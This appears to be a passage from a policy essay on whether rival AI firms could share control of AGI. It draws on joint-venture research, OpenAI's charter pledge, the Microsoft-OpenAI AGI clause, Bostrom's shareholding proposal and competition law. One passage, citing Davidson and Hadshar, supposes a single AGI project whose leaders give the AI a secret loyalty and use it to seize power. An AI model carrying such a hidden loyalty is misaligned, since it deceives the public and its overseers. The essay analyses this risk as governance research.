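A joint venture, which two or more firms own together, is in one respect a closer comparison than a merged army, because the partners already have courts to protect them. Researchers have studied hundreds of joint ventures but disagree about whether equality between partners helps.

*The Way to Win in Cross-Border Alliances* (Bleeke and Ernst, 1991) examined 49 alliances between large companies. It counted an alliance as a success only if both partners achieved their aims and recovered their cost of capital. Sixty percent of the alliances with equal ownership succeeded, compared with 31 percent of those with unequal ownership. *Factors in the Instability of International Joint Ventures* (Blodgett, 1992) also found equal ownership more stable than a majority stake.

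*How to Make a Global Joint Venture Work* (Killing, 1982) found that, in a sample of 37 ventures, those that one parent company managed did better than those in which both parents shared the decisions. This is compatible with the evidence in favor of equal ownership, because two firms can own equal shares of a business and still let one of them run it. Equal ownership protects each partner's profits without requiring them to keep agreeing, as shared management does. Shared control of an AI system would require shared management, the arrangement that did worse in Killing's sample.

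*When Competition Eclipses Cooperation* (Park and Russo, 1996) found that, among 204 joint ventures in electronics, those between direct competitors were more likely to fail.

Most joint ventures don't last long, whoever owns them. In *Is Your Strategic Alliance Really a Sale?* (1995), Bleeke and Ernst put the median life of an alliance at about seven years and reported that nearly 80 percent of joint ventures end with one partner selling out. A sale need not mean the venture failed, since it may have done its job and the departing partner is paid. In *Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire* (1991), Kogut found that buyouts among 92 American ventures tended to follow unexpectedly fast growth in the venture's market, so a venture can lose an owner because it is doing well.

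A buyout is a failure of shared control even if both firms profit from it, because one of them ends up in sole command. In Fearon and Laitin's terms, the elimination cost between firms is usually low, because one can pay the other to leave instead of fighting it. A firm that sells out also loses far less than a defeated rebel, so firms have less reason to fear entering a joint venture.

Kogut's result is worrying for a shared AI system because a sudden jump in the system's value could lead one partner to buy out the other just as the system was becoming decisive. A court could enforce a ban on buyouts in the founding contract, but the owners could agree to cancel the ban if the price were high enough, so the public could not rely on two firms to keep checking each other.

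### OpenAI's pledge to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, adopted when the company was much smaller, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

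In its charter, OpenAI promises to join a rival project without asking for shared control, such as a seat on the project's board or a veto over its AI. OpenAI would in effect disarm first and negotiate its protection when the condition for joining was met, although it would still have computers and researchers to offer in exchange.

The pledge is also hard to enforce. OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to success, and no other company has a contract that lets it sue. If two firms each believe they are ahead, a promise to help the leader doesn't require either to stop.

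OpenAI's newer statement of principles, published in April 2026, does not mention the pledge to step aside (Euronews, 2026). In the statement, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such collaboration might come closer to shared control than the old pledge would have, but the statement does not commit OpenAI to any particular form of collaboration. OpenAI does not appear to have formally withdrawn the charter, and Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a newsletter article on events up to September 2026, still treats the charter's definition of AGI as current.

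### What happened to the Microsoft and OpenAI clause on AGI

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is the best real example of two firms tying their rights to the arrival of AGI. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019. Under the original terms, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI might have used this power to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

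The two companies then revised the terms twice in six months, first in an agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced in October and again in one that OpenAI (2026) announced the following April:

| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI alone | OpenAI, but an independent expert panel must verify it | No effect on OpenAI's payments |
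| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive until AGI | Exclusive until AGI, with rights to models and products through 2032 even after AGI | Non-exclusive through 2032 |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Until AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

The Decoder concluded that the AGI clause was gone. OpenAI announced only that the payments no longer depend on its technological progress. Tech Trenches reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

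The original clause resembled the merger deadline in Sudan, except that one side could decide when the deadline had arrived. The expert panel was a sensible fix because it took that decision away from the party that stood to gain. The April revision went further by tying the payments to dates, which neither company can bring forward by redefining a term.

Fixed dates made the partnership more predictable but did not settle who should control AGI. Under the published terms, if OpenAI built a decisive system in 2028, Microsoft would have a licence to it for four years, whether or not that was safe, but it would have no licence to one built in 2033.

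Microsoft and OpenAI never came close to sharing control. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft had rights to model weights as well as finished products. It could also pursue AGI alone, though its computing power was limited if it used OpenAI's technology before AGI was reached. The published terms mention no Microsoft veto over what OpenAI trains or releases. The deal is closer to Goldstein and Salib's proposal for the United States and China, in which each side can use the same model without the other's permission.

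Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has also fallen, from about 27 percent after the October 2025 restructuring to 24 percent in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). But the two companies still have strong reasons to cooperate. Microsoft earned $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in a single quarter, almost 11 percent of its sales. That income and the knowledge that neither could destroy the other probably helped them renegotiate peacefully.

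### Shares in one AGI company

In one version of Bostrom's proposal for worldwide shareholding in AGI companies, a single company leads. Its host government could subsidise it and obstruct its competitors, and the company could buy those competitors and merge them into its own work. Rival firms would therefore share one AI system, at least as shareholders.

The proposal deals well with the losers' fear of getting nothing, because the owners of a company that sold itself to the winner could hold shares in the winner, somewhat as South Africa's officers kept their salaries and pensions under a new government. Bostrom also argues that if powerful people in many countries own shares, they will have a personal interest in defending everyone's property rights. Putting some of the data centres abroad would make it harder for the host government to seize the company.

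The votes could be far more concentrated than the profits. Bostrom describes three classes of shares that receive the same kind of profits but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If 1 percent of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and all the others carried one, the holders of that 1 percent would have about 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would prefer both profits and votes to be widely held. Even with equal votes, a majority could act without the rest.

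The company could decline a project and the government could forbid one, so each would check the other. This is the closest the proposal comes to a mutual veto. It protects other shareholders only while the company and the government remain independent, but the single-company version starts by asking the government to favour that company. Bostrom wants the government to promise in laws and treaties not to nationalise the company. A later government could repeal the laws, and the shareholders would then be relying for protection on the government that had broken the promise.

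Bostrom also allows for several AGI companies with open shareholding, which would be closer to the present situation. That version avoids putting everything under one management, but rivals would no longer be sharing one system.

### What the leading firms promised in September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies agreed on inspection by independent evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the development of the most powerful models in three stages. StartupCafe's *OpenAI (ChatGPT) renunță la listarea la bursă în 2026* (2026) lists the stages as wider access for independent evaluators, then common safety standards among large companies in democracies, and then coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same access as Anthropic would. Elon Musk and Google's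 Demis Hassabis also supported Amodei's proposal.

Oreskovic's *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (2026) reports that Altman had already suggested a coordinated plan might be coming. He later described a new internal control at OpenAI. The company now prepares a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run will be safe, before a large run that it expects to make a model much more capable. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he hopes other laboratories will build on this approach.

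That month, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working on a safety framework for several weeks, but he gave no details. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) also reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require laboratories to submit new models to independent evaluators. Senators were drafting another bill that would let the commerce secretary test models before release. Either law would help because the state could then punish a company that kept evaluators out.

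Inspecting a company does not give the inspector a share of command. An evaluator inside OpenAI might discover that a model was dangerous and warn the public, but OpenAI would still decide what to do with the model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would gain a vote in the other's decisions. Each company would keep its own models, computers and managers, just as two armies that exchanged observers would remain separate.

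Evaluators could still make the companies' promises more believable, as the British advisers may have done for South Africa's merged army. They might also make the companies less afraid to pool their AI systems later, because each would know more about what its rivals had built. But the British team worked inside an army that the parties had already agreed to merge, and the AI companies have made no such agreement.

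### Competition law and the case for staying separate

The state that could protect a pooled AI project might also forbid it under competition law. American law restricts mergers that would substantially reduce competition and agreements between competitors to limit output. InfoCom reports that lawyers have warned that even coordinating on safety might count as an illegal restriction of output by the large AI laboratories. A pooled project would go much further, since each firm would have to stop training its own frontier models. OpenAI's old pledge would raise a similar question if it led to an agreement to stop competing with another company.

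Amodei suggested that the government consider exempting cooperation on safety from competition law. Lehane thought this unnecessary, and Altman said companies need not wait for an exemption before giving the public more assurance. Lehane and Altman may be right about inspections, which each company can allow on its own. A joint decision to delay a model is less clearly legal, and Bostrom's single company might need the government to waive competition law altogether. If the government could later withdraw the waiver, it would have a power over the company that no other shareholder had.

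Aidan Gomez, the head of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects that the leading laboratories could use stricter safety rules to preserve their lead and set standards for everyone else. Peace agreements carry a similar risk, since the strongest armed groups may divide power among themselves and leave others out.

Davidson and Hadshar make a broader case for keeping rivals apart. Their best guess is that combining Western AGI development into one project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Competing companies have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's misconduct. They also have to sell their best systems to keep up, which gives other people access. A single project would lose both checks, and its leaders might find it easier to give the AI a secret loyalty and use it to seize power.

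A joint project could have its own checks. Davidson and Hadshar suggest, for example, that many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But managers or officials could cancel such a rule as easily as Burundi's ethnic quota was evaded, whereas a company with real competitors has to respond to them to survive.

The main argument for pooling is that separate companies may race each other and neglect safety. Davidson and Hadshar think regulation could limit this, and that companies might also compete to look safer. They admit they could be wrong, especially if the government can't regulate several projects well or protect all of them from theft. A single project might have better security, but it might also provoke earlier and more serious attacks and push China to speed up.

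新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet, reported in October that Altman had named a merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as one possible outcome of the AI race. The report is secondhand and describes a scenario, not an offer. Joint-venture research suggests that if the companies did pursue a merger, they should agree early on who could buy out whom, because an ordinary buyout could give one of them sole control without breaking any contract.
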